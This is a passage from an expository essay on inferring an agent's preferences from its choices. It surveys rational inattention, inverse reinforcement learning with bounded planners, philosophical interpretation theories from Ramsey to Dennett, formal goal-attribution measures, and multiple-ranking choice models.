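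Suppose the bridge is quicker on 36 percent of mornings, the quicker route is worth 1 and the slower one 0, and β = 1. The best policy is to take the bridge on 40.5 percent of the mornings when it is quicker and 8.4 percent of the others. Overall, that is 20 percent of mornings, the same as the habit in the example. The commuter leans towards the tunnel because it is usually quicker and finding out when it isn't takes effort.

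Lieder and Griffiths report that rational inattention can explain why people don't become more frugal as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free. It can also explain why adding an option to a menu sometimes makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. Howes and colleagues explain such decoy effects along similar lines.

The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test for this kind of behaviour in 2015. The observer needs to know how often each state of the world occurs, what each option is worth in each state, and how often the person chooses each option in each state. First, no other option would have been better on average across the occasions when the person chooses a given option. Second, a person who faces several decision problems must not be able to do better overall by swapping the ways they pay attention to them. For example,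 if bad weather doubles the time the commuter can save by choosing the right route, her choices must not become less accurate. Caplin and Dean proved that behaviour meets both conditions exactly when it is optimal for some cost of information.

The commuter meets the first condition if she wants to save time. Each route is the quicker one 73 percent of the times she takes it. If she wanted the slower route, she would do better to switch every time, so the test rules that preference out. It also rules out a preference for the tunnel regardless of traffic, since she would then do better never to take the bridge. But she would still pass if she cared about speed and also enjoyed the tunnel a little, as long as the enjoyment was worth no more than about 0.46. So the test only narrows down what she might want.

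### Estimating the limits along with the aims

In most real settings, an observer knows neither the agent's aims nor its limits. Jacob et al. use an agent in a maze to show why the observer needs to infer the two together. The agent goes to a blue star when there is nothing else, and to an orange star when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. No reward function would make all three routes optimal, but they make sense if the agent prefers the orange star and can only search a limited number of steps ahead.

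Jacob et al.'s method assumes that an agent runs a search algorithm whose answers improve the longer it runs, and stops it after an unknown number of steps. The observer estimates this "inference budget" and the rewards at the same time. Jacob et al. tested the method on five simulated agents, which looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44 percent of their moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, which suggests that the remaining mistakes came from the estimated rewards, and that an observer can misjudge what an agent wants even after estimating its limits correctly.

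The advantage was much smaller with people. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three, the two methods identified the colour about equally often. In chess, the method predicted 44.17 percent of moves, against 43.77 percent for a rival model that varied how far players relied on search instead of their first instincts. The estimated budgets were more informative. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if they measured how hard players were thinking. But Jacob et al. assumed that the players wanted to win, so the chess results show how to infer a player's limits from known aims.

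*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* makes a similar assumption about drivers. Its simulated drivers choose which objects to keep in mind by weighing the benefits for their plans against the effort of tracking each object, and they may be biased towards noticing or ignoring certain things. In one scenario, a driver who tends to overlook ice crosses each of two icy patches between traffic cones about equally often. The researchers gave standard inverse reinforcement learning the driver's true rewards and let it add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and adjust the driver's randomness and discount rate. The best fit was a much more erratic driver who crossed only the first patch and sometimes never reached the goal.

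This shows that treating an oversight as a liking can lead to bad predictions as well as an implausible account of what the driver wants. Some other reward function might still reproduce the driver, because the researchers tried only those two bonuses. Some oversights are also hard to detect. The method was less accurate about a bias towards ignoring parked cars, because hitting one is so bad that drivers usually paid attention to them anyway.

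Forgetting can be just as misleading. In *More Than Irrational*, a simulated agent must look at an object in one room, remember it and walk to the matching object at one of two exits. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the correct exit. If it has a 40 percent chance of forgetting at each step, it looks several times before leaving, and at 70 percent it goes back to check. An agent that forgets immediately doesn't look and picks an exit at random. It has the same reward function as the others, though it might seem not to care which exit it reaches. In this experiment, which involved no people, an observer that knew the task and the reward reduced the error in its estimate of the forgetting rate by 90 percent within 45 steps.

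In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Their model gives each person a single reward function but lets the distance they look ahead change from moment to moment. They compared it with a standard method that assumes people plan with unlimited foresight, and with one that copies people's actions without inferring a reward function.

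| Method | Actions predicted: road crossing | Actions predicted: overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling foresight improved the predictions considerably, although copying still did better. The inferred rewards changed less. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 for road crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not much lower than the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. In these tasks, a more realistic account of how people plan changed the explanation of their behaviour much more than the estimate of what they wanted.

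### Choosing the costs to fit

An obvious worry is that any behaviour can look efficient if the observer is free to choose the costs. The commuter takes the bridge 40.5 percent of the time when β = 1, and at least three stories explain this equally well:

| Habit: takes the bridge | Preference |
|---|---|
| 20% of the time | Bridge is worth 1 more |
| 40.5% of the time | Indifferent |
| 64.9% of the time | Tunnel is worth 1 more |

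If an agent chooses every option some of the time, an observer can assume any utilities and find a habit that makes the observed choices optimal. The observer therefore can't infer anything about the agent's preferences from a single set of choices without other evidence about the habit.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs raise a version of this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. Resource-rational models appeal to limited time in one area, limited memory in another and the effort of communicating in a third. They argue that without a restriction on what counts as a limit, researchers may tell "just-so" stories that fit the data but explain little. They propose using the same limit in every area, on how much information a person can store or transmit.

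Lieder and Griffiths reply that mental capacities are real properties of the brain and that researchers can measure them separately. If researchers have to estimate how demanding a computation is from the behaviour they want to explain, they should judge the model by whether it predicts other behaviour. This is a good answer in principle, and the chess budgets partly meet this standard because they rise with playing time and skill. But Lieder and Griffiths admit that capacities are still difficult to measure, which makes their models hard to refute in practice.

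Caplin and Dean's test provides a further reply. Some behaviour fails it even though it puts no restriction on the cost of information. Suppose a commuter wants to save time, but whichever route she takes usually turns out to be the slower one. She would fail the test however much information cost her. The test can rule out her behaviour because the observer sees what she does in different traffic conditions, and because the cost applies only to learning about the traffic. If choosing the bridge could also have a cost, she would pass.

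A similar problem arises when an observer is free to choose which aims to attribute to people. In some experiments, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn points for correct answers. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence before answering than they would if they were maximising points per second. Their strategy may be inefficient, or they may also care about being right. If the observer treats every inefficiency as a sign of some further aim, nobody can count as inefficient. The observer needs separate evidence that these people value accuracy, such as a willingness to give up points for it in other tasks.

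### Whose aims the mind serves

Showing that a way of deciding is efficient for some aim doesn't show that the aim is the agent's own. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, as part of the problem its designer has to solve. A machine that sorts letters into the right bins serves the post office's aim, but it may not want anything itself.

Natural selection did much to shape human minds, and it favours traits that lead to more descendants. If human decision-making turned out to serve reproduction more efficiently than any other aim, the view would seem to imply that everyone's strongest preference is to have descendants. This is plainly false of someone who has decided against having children and takes care to avoid it.

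The best reply is that people also learn during their lives. Nobody evolved to play chess, but players think harder against stronger opponents and when they have more time, which makes sense if they want to win. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people's strategies become closer to resource-rational as they gain experience of a new environment. An observer could therefore look at what a person's thinking gets better at with practice, and give less weight to tendencies everyone is born with.

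This helps with chess and commuting, where the relevant skills are clearly learned. It helps less with food or sex, because selection also shaped what people find rewarding, and so what they learn to pursue. Someone who has become very good at finding sweets may still wish to eat fewer of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued that some habits are accidents of evolutionary history, and if so, they may not be efficient for any aim. Lieder and Griffiths respond that such habits may suit a mixture of present and past environments. That may be true, but nobody can observe the past environments directly, so researchers have one more assumption to choose when fitting a model.

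### The snack as a habit

About half of the Amsterdam workers chose a healthy snack in advance, and about 17 percent chose one on the day. The habit model can explain this as a preference for fruit. Suppose a worker's habit is to choose fruit 17 percent of the time, and that on the day the worker simply follows it. If β = 1 when the worker chooses a week ahead, and fruit is worth about 1.6 more than an unhealthy snack, the worker will choose fruit about half the time. (The workers can't all have been alike in this way, or about 17 of them would have switched from an unhealthy snack to a healthy one, and only about five did.)

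The figures also fit a preference for Mars bars. Perhaps people gave little thought to a snack they wouldn't eat for a week, and chose between healthy and unhealthy ones roughly at random. If they thought harder on the day, with β = 1, and an unhealthy snack was worth about 1.6 more to them, they would again choose fruit 17 percent of the time.

Lieder and Griffiths count overriding an automatic response as part of the effort of making a decision. Reaching for a Mars bar is probably more automatic when it is right there, which supports the explanation that the worker who switched prefers the apple. But if the switch is the only evidence that resisting the Mars bar took effort, we have assumed the effort to fit the behaviour. A better test would vary how long workers have to decide on the day. If they took fruit more often when they had longer to think, and were no less hungry, that would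 be evidence that they preferred it.

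## Preferences as what the best interpretation assigns

An observer using any of the last three views must settle something else about a commuter before working out what she wants, such as which of her choices are mistakes, how she plans or how much effort thinking takes her. But much of the evidence about those things is the same behaviour the observer uses to infer what she wants. Some philosophers conclude that we should attribute beliefs, desires and abilities to an agent together, and judge them as a whole by how much sense they make of what the agent does. On their view, an agent prefers x to y if the best overall interpretation of the agent ranks x above y. An observer who has found that interpretation can't be wrong about what the agent prefers, because there is no further fact about the agent's preferences to discover.

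On this view, the chess player who overlooks a checkmate still counts as wanting to win, because that desire makes sense of her training, her other moves and her annoyance when a friend points out what she missed.

### Measuring belief and desire together

Whether someone accepts a gamble depends on how likely they think each outcome is and how much they want it, so an observer who knows neither seems unable to infer either from the person's choice. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to infer both.

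He started with something the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. Suppose a diner prefers fish to stew, but is indifferent between fish on heads with stew on tails and the reverse. The diner must think heads and tails equally likely. The observer can then use the coin to measure desires. If the diner is indifferent between chicken for certain and a coin toss between fish and stew, chicken's value is halfway between theirs. If fish is worth 1 and stew 0, chicken is worth 0.5. If the diner is also indifferent between pie for certain and a coin toss between fish and chicken, pie is worth 0.75.

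With these numbers, the observer can measure any other belief. Suppose the diner is indifferent between pie for certain and a gamble that gives fish if it rains tomorrow and stew if it doesn't, and the rain makes no difference to how good the dishes are. The diner's degree of belief in rain is then

[u(pie) − u(stew)] / [u(fish) − u(stew)] = 0.75.

The method works only if the diner's choices are consistent. Someone who chooses as Allais's subjects did will give different answers depending on which gambles the observer uses. Ramsey knew that people don't always do what they think is most likely to get them what they want, but he thought the theory that they do was still a useful approximation. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it is false.

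### Radical interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson added language to the problem. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker, Kurt, without knowing what Kurt's words mean or what he believes. Kurt tends to say "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. If Kurt usually notices the weather, the sentence probably means that it is raining, but if he could be wrong about everything, it could mean anything. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter therefore assumes, as far as possible, that Kurt is consistent and right about most things. Davidson argued that if we could not interpret someone as largely consistent and correct by our own standards, we would have no reason to think they had beliefs at all. He later extended the method to desires by asking which of two sentences a speaker would rather have come true.

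David Lewis, another American philosopher, asked in 1974 how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Another, Lewis's version of charity, requires Karl to believe and want what he ought to, given the life he has had. So if Karl's evidence would have misled us too, the best interpretation may well include the false belief we would have formed.

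Lewis needed charity because odd desires can explain ordinary behaviour if we combine them with odd beliefs. Suppose Karl walks to a cafe. He may want coffee and think the cafe sells it, or he may want a saucer of mud and think the cafe sells that. Either way, he has a good reason to go. Lewis later used the saucer of mud, an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, to argue that some desires are too strange to attribute to anyone without special evidence.

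Charity makes the descriptive question of what Karl prefers depend partly on a normative one, because the interpreter needs a view about what it is reasonable to want. This does little harm in the mud example. It is more worrying when both alternatives are reasonable, since an interpreter who values health highly may find a desire for health in people who don't have much of one. Lewis hoped that there would be no real ties, and thought that if two perfect interpretations of Karl remained, we had not yet found all the principles. Davidson was more relaxed, and compared some differences between interpretations to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. But the two scales always agree about which of two days was warmer, so the comparison doesn't cover the possibility that two interpretations disagree about which of two things Karl prefers.

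### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett turned interpretation into a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way.

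*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which leaves its parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch the heating on when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature" and predicts the same behaviour. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

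Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were real patterns in behaviour, not fictions. A picture of an elephant made of dots contains a real pattern even if some of the dots are out of place, and an agent's errors are like the misplaced dots. However, Dennett accepted that two interpreters might see different patterns in the same behaviour, treat different parts of it as error, and predict it equally well. Then, he thought, there might be no fact about which of them was right.

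### Agents who don't see what follows

Suppose Ann can win $100 by saying correctly whether 1,517 is prime, and she says that it is. But 1,517 is 37 × 41, so the obvious explanation is that she wanted the money and made a mistake. Ann knows the rules of arithmetic, though, and an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from what it believes. So an interpreter who assumes she is ideally rational can't attribute this mistake to her. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. It affects Ramsey's method too, because ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and never makes a conclusion less probable than a premise that entails it.

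The interpreter could say that Ann misheard the question, or that she didn't want $100. Both are worse explanations than the obvious one, that she failed to compute the answer. The second also shows how an interpreter who overlooks a failure to compute can make a false claim about an agent's preferences.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that a person's beliefs come in fragments. Each fragment is consistent and includes everything that follows from it, but different fragments guide different actions, and the person may never put them together. Lewis gave an example from his time in Princeton, when he believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he didn't notice because he used different ones on different occasions.

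Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed this into a theory of choice. They point out that many people struggle to think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. What people can use depends on how the question comes up. Elga and Rayo therefore give the agent a separate set of probabilities for each kind of choice situation, and in situation c the agent picks the option a with the highest value of

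Σ P_c(s) u(a, s),

where s ranges over the possible states of the world and P_c(s) is the probability available to the agent in that situation.

Stalnaker's fragments don't by themselves explain Ann's answer, because a fragment containing the rules of arithmetic would also contain the fact that 1,517 is not prime. Elga and Rayo require the probabilities to respect only logical facts that are obvious given what the agent is attending to. So Ann can assign a probability of 0.8 to 1,517 being prime, which makes answering "yes" worth $80 on average and "no" worth $20. If somebody then asks her to multiply 37 by 41, the probability drops to zero and she changes her answer.

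Ann's desire for $100 explains both answers. Her ranking of the answers reversed only because she ranked them as means to the money, and she always preferred more money to less. Fragmented belief can therefore explain some choice reversals without attributing conflicting aims to the agent. It probably can't explain the mug experiment, because sellers and choosers could all see the mug and the prices, and it isn't clear what knowledge one group could have retrieved that the other failed to.

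An interpreter who is free to choose how a person's beliefs divide into fragments can make any behaviour fit any aim, as can one who is free to choose how much time and effort thinking takes. So we need independent evidence of the divisions, such as what the person can remember when we ask in different ways. And if beliefs can be fragmented, perhaps desires can be too.

### Where the preferences are

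Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a further problem. A restaurant offers Xi'an noodles and eggplant, and you lean slightly towards the eggplant. Then you notice that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which you have always liked less than Xi'an noodles. Now you are drawn to the Xi'an noodles.

Howes and colleagues would say that you have had one stable ranking all along but can only consult it through unreliable samples. If you find that the Xi'an noodles clearly beat a similar dish, that is a hint that they are good. Aronowitz contrasts this with an account adapted from work by Thomas Icard, in which you have no stored ranking and your preferences are just your tendencies to produce certain samples. Icard compares this to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell-shaped curve, although nothing in the box represents the curve.

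Aronowitz gives the two models identical mathematics. They predict the same choices, but in the first your preferences stay the same when the third dish appears, and in the second they depend on the menu. Aronowitz argues that we can't break the tie by picking the model that makes you more rational, because the ideal theory doesn't specify how an agent's parts should fit together, so we can't use it to decide which part of an imperfect agent to call its preferences. An interpreter could accept that there is no fact about which model is right, but then there may also be no fact about whether you preferred the Xi'an noodles before you saw the rest of the menu.

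### When everything has a goal

"The best interpretation" is vague, and several researchers have tried to define it mathematically. It isn't enough to say that an agent has a goal if its behaviour is the best way to achieve it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) studies a definition of this kind. The observer imagines an environment for the system and an event that counts as success. This interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success happens at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, so it need not match the real one.

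McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and most have many. Some of these interpretations are trivial. If success is impossible in the imagined environment, no behaviour does better than any other, so even a stone has a permissible interpretation.

They also ask whether an observer can go on attributing sensible beliefs as the system learns. If the system has no limits on its thinking, the observer can always do this by updating the attributed beliefs with Bayes's rule, provided the observer also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. This assumption makes sense because once the system has succeeded, nothing it does next can change whether it succeeds at least once. With limited memory, this way of updating can fail, and the best behaviour may even be random. So limited agents have interpretations too, but the beliefs in them need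 not change as a rational agent's would.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that the missing requirement is that a goal should let us predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, and "carry out this particular policy" should not count as a goal.

### Attributing utility functions to physical objects

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to define the preferences of anything in a physical world, without first deciding which things are agents. His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that change state at each time step according to a fixed rule. An object is a pattern in a finite group of cells, and a utility function u gives a number to each complete history of the world. If str@i means that the object str exists at time i, the probability that it has the utility function u is

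P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

Here P(u) is higher for utility functions that are simpler to describe, and P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put that object there at that time. Oesterheld says that such a world contains only the pattern of cells and no "true intentions". He therefore treats "the object has the goal u" as equivalent to "someone with the goal u chose the object".

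The formula favours goals that few other objects would have served equally well. Suppose a chooser picks at random from whichever of 1,000 possible objects are best for its goal. If 10 are best for goal A and 500 are best for goal B, a chooser with goal A picks each of its 10 with probability 0.1, while a chooser with goal B picks each of its 500 with probability 0.002. If the two goals were equally plausible to begin with, an object that is among the best for both is 50 times as likely to have goal A as goal B. This is why Oesterheld doesn't credit objects with a desire to increase entropy, or disorder, which increases almost whatever they do.

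Oesterheld acknowledges that the starting probabilities are subjective and that philosophers disagree about what a rational chooser would do. The formula also gives every object some distribution over utility functions. For a stone, he expects most of the probability to go to constant functions, which rank nothing above anything else.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues let the observer conclude that a system has no goals. They compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule d that gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions. An agent description consists of a utility function u and an error rate ε: the system takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε, and some other action otherwise. The two kinds start with equal probability, so after observing the system's behaviour,

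P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the weighted average probability that the agent descriptions give to the system's actions, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In each agent description, the triangle's goal was one of the balloons. In the device descriptions, its next move depended on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. In the table, a lower score means the descriptions predicted the movements better.

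| Triangle's behaviour | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The scores are natural logarithms, so a difference of 6.9 for the triangle that went straight to the balloon means it was about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The triangle that took 66 steps also counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there. The triangle that changed direction counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals. Without that allowance, its agent score was 92.1, and it would have counted as a device.

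The random triangle was assigned a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither kind of description predicted its behavior well. On this account, a sufficiently incompetent agent therefore has no preferences, even if it is trying to reach a balloon.

The result depends on which device descriptions the observer allows. If any computer program is allowed, one such program is "find the best actions for goal u and take them", which is hardly longer than the description of the goal, so the observer can describe every agent briefly as a device. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which makes attributing a goal worthwhile when it saves the observer a lot of computation.

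### Simple goals that are hard to achieve by luck

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a measure that compares an agent with a randomly chosen policy. For a given goal, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* defines the intelligence of a program G as

g(G) = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)], with π drawn at random from ξ.

L(π) is the expected loss from following policy π, given the agent's beliefs, and a lower loss means the policy serves the goal better. (The full definition also allows the loss to depend on the agent's own program.) G* is the policy the program actually follows, and ξ is a probability distribution over policies. If one random policy in eight would do at least as well as the agent, g is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

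This works for a goal that we already know. To find the goal as well, we also have to penalise contrived ones. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research plan by Kosoy, defines how much of an agent a policy π is as the highest value, over all computable utility functions U and beliefs M, of

[the smallest K(π′) among policies π′ that serve U at least as well as π] − K(U, M).

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something, so K(U, M) is the cost of describing the goal and the beliefs together. Kosoy also considers variants that compare the agent with random policies, as g does. If we know the agent's beliefs, a simple version gives each goal the score

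−log₂ Pr[a random policy serves U at least as well as the agent does] − K(U).

Suppose an agent makes 20 yes-or-no moves, and 15 of them are right for a goal that takes 3 bits to describe. Coin flips would get at least 15 right with probability 0.0207 (21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences). That probability corresponds to 5.6 bits (−log₂ 0.0207), and subtracting the 3 bits that describe the goal leaves 2.6.

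| Goal | Moves right | Gain (bits) | Cost (bits) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple goal | 15 | 5.6 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Making exactly these 20 moves | 20 | 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| The opposite of the simple goal | 5 | 0.01 | about 3 | about −3 |
| The simple goal, for a weaker agent | 11 | 1.3 | 3 | −1.7 |

The goal of making exactly these moves fits perfectly, but describing it takes as many bits as it gains. The opposite goal gains almost nothing, because a random policy would get at least 5 moves right 99.4 percent of the time. Even the simple goal gains enough bits to offset its description only if the agent gets at least 14 moves right, so 11 would not have been enough.

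### Which assumptions do the work

Simplicity alone cannot single out a reward function. The measure rules out the opposite goal, which is about as simple as the original, by assuming that agents do better than chance at getting what they want. Orseau and colleagues' formula would not separate the two goals in this example. It gives equal weight to every error rate from 0 to 1, so an agent that pursues the simple goal and errs 5 times is exactly as likely as one that pursues the opposite goal and errs 15 times. Excluding error rates above one half would fix this, but that again assumes that agents do better than chance.

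The number of bits needed to describe a goal depends on the language we use. Kosoy notes that changing the language changes the measure by at most a constant, which matters little for an agent with very complex behaviour. But it matters for 20 moves, because in a language where the simple goal takes 6 bits instead of 3, the net gain of 2.6 bits becomes a loss of 0.4.

The result also depends on how the random policies are chosen, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests making simple ones more likely. Suppose the right answer is always "yes", and the policy of always saying "yes" has a probability of one in sixteen. Then even an agent that gets all 20 moves right can gain at most 4 bits, because it might just be following that simple policy.

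The example gave the agent's beliefs, but usually an observer has to infer them too. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that we can change an agent's beliefs and utilities together without changing the decisions it faces, so behaviour can determine at most their product. If Ann seems not to care what happens when it rains, she may be indifferent, or she may be certain that it won't rain.

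An agent that does only slightly better than chance can still count as having preferences if we watch it for long enough. Getting 110 moves right out of 200 is no more accurate than 11 out of 20, but it gains about 3.5 bits, just enough to offset the bits needed to describe the simple goal. Getting 1,100 right out of 2,000 gains about 18. But if someone wants the simple goal and does worse than chance because of a systematic mistake, getting only 5 moves in 20 right, the measure attributes the opposite goal to them, by a margin that grows the longer the mistake continues. The observer can avoid this by attributing a false belief to the person, but only if that belief takes few bits to describe or also explains other things they do.

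Kosoy hopes that highly competent agents have nearly unique utility functions, but accepts that there is no canonical way to assign one to a rock. The version of this conjecture in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* turned out to be false, though a weaker one may be true. People are somewhere between rocks and perfect agents. Kosoy compares their values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a fair defence of attributing approximate preferences, but two good interpretations of a person can disagree completely about what the person prefers, while different ways of drawing the sun's edge barely move its centre.

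### The snack in a whole life

Two choices are not enough to interpret a worker who asked for an apple and then took a Mars bar. Wanting healthy snacks explains only one of the choices. Choosing by coin flip would do at least as well three times out of four, so this goal gains only 0.4 bits. Wanting unhealthy snacks gains the same.

Suppose the worker did this every week for 20 weeks. Wanting healthy snacks would account for 20 of the 40 choices and still gain less than 1 bit. "Plan to eat healthily, but eat what is tempting on the day" would account for all 40 and gain 40 bits, far more than it takes to describe. On that evidence, the worker prefers an apple for next week and a Mars bar for today. Kosoy suggests that someone whose preferences change over time may still behave like a single agent, because their earlier and later selves cooperate. The workers who switched did not cooperate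 with their earlier selves.

Davidson and Lewis would want to know more about the worker. If she keeps chocolate out of the house, avoids the vending machine and is annoyed with herself afterwards, the best interpretation is probably that she prefers the apple and gives in to temptation. If she enjoys the Mars bar, forgets about the apple and does nothing to stop herself next time, she probably prefers the Mars bar, and asked for fruit because it sounded like a good idea. Some workers will have done a bit of both, and good interpretations of their behaviour may differ on which snack, if either, they prefer.

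## Views that deny a single stable ordering

Two interpretations that disagree about a worker's favourite snack might both be partly right, because she may rank the snacks in more than one way. On the views described so far, a single ranking lies behind an agent's choices, though some of these views let it have gaps. Other economists and philosophers doubt that such a ranking exists. Some think a person holds several rankings at once, and that different ones determine her choices on different occasions. Others think people have no ranking of most options until they need one, and then work it out on the spot.

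### A different ranking for different menus

A restaurant customer orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when the menu also includes frogs' legs. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) explains them with two rankings. The customer ranks chicken above steak in most restaurants, but steak above chicken wherever frogs' legs are available, perhaps because a kitchen that serves them probably cooks a good steak. In general, a set of rankings explains an agent's behaviour if whatever the agent picks from a menu is the best option there according to at least one of the rankings.

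One objection is that enough rankings can explain any choices. If we write one ranking for each option, with that option at the top, then whatever the agent picks will be at the top of some ranking. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of rankings that fits the agent's choices. An agent whose choices fit a single ranking is rational in the usual sense, and the more rankings are needed, the weaker the explanation is.

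Explaining an agent's choices among N options never takes more than N − 1 rankings. When all N options are available, there is some option b that the agent doesn't pick. For each other option a, one ranking puts a first and b second. If the agent picks a from some menu, the ranking with a at the top explains the choice. If it picks b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with that option at the top makes b the best of the rest.

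Two rankings can therefore explain any choices among three dishes. The rankings "fish, chicken, stew" and "stew, chicken, fish" together account for everything the circular diner does. The customer who changes his order when he sees frogs' legs is also choosing among three dishes, so the fact that two rankings fit his choices is no evidence that he has two rankings.

The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is more informative when there are more options. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, nearly all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings. For 30 dishes, their proof implies that fewer than one pattern in 10²⁰⁰ can be explained by fewer than 29 rankings. If a customer used one ranking when a menu included frogs' legs and another when it didn't, two rankings would still explain their choices, which would be hard to attribute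 to chance.

But the count can also make simple behaviour look complicated. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, to avoid seeming greedy, needs four rankings if there are 16 slices. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale needs more than 40 if there are 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude. They suggest that the voter is better described as balancing two opposed rankings every time, and that the frogs' legs story appeals to us partly because we can easily say when each ranking applies.

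### Rankings that compete in every choice

Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, model choice as a balance among motives. Their agent holds several rankings at once, each weighted by the strength of a motive, and combines them by something like a vote. The main requirement on the voting rule is that it be monotonic, which means that if a chosen option moves up in some of the rankings and the order of the other options stays the same, the agent must still choose it.

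Suppose a customer buying wine has two motives, thrift with a weight of 0.55 and quality with a weight of 0.45. On thrift, she ranks the bottles from cheapest to most expensive, and on quality she ranks them the other way round. The top option in each ranking gets 1 point, the bottom one gets 0, and a middle option, if there is one, gets 0.6. If the shop has only a cheap and a mid-priced bottle, the cheap one wins with a weighted score of 0.55 to 0.45. If it also has an expensive bottle, the mid-priced one wins with 0.6, against 0.55 for the cheap one and 0.45 for the expensive one. Economists call this shift toward the middle option the compromise effect.

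The diner with circular preferences needs three motives. Suppose the motives have equal weight and give the rankings "fish, chicken, stew", "chicken, stew, fish" and "stew, fish, chicken". Two of the three rankings put fish above chicken, two put chicken above stew, and two put stew above fish. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities in an election can form a cycle like this.

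But Green and Hojman prove that the model can generate any pattern of choices, under almost any monotonic rule, if we are free to pick the rankings and their weights. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, similarly find that even researchers who know exactly how a person's "selves" combine their preferences usually can't test the theory unless they limit the number of selves. In their working paper, they also show that for a large class of rules, five "reasons" are generally enough to explain each "mistake".

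Limiting the number of rankings to two does rule out some patterns of choice. With three options, two rankings can explain the wine but not the circular diner. Whenever only two dishes are available, the ranking with more weight decides, and choices made from a single ranking can't form a circle. So a theory that people are torn between two motives, such as money and altruism, could turn out to be wrong. We would need some reason besides the choices to think that there are two motives, just as we needed separate evidence of how much effort thinking takes. Even then, several sets of rankings may fit the choices. Green and Hojman's earlier paper, *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, uses all the sets that fit a person's choices to put bounds on how much a change benefits that person.

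### Preferences that need unanimous agreement

Suppose that a person's rankings don't vote, and the person prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. This gives incomplete preferences, and a theorem shows that it covers a great many of them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, keep the standard axioms for choices between gambles but let the agent leave some pairs unranked. They prove that there is then a set U of utility functions such that

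p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

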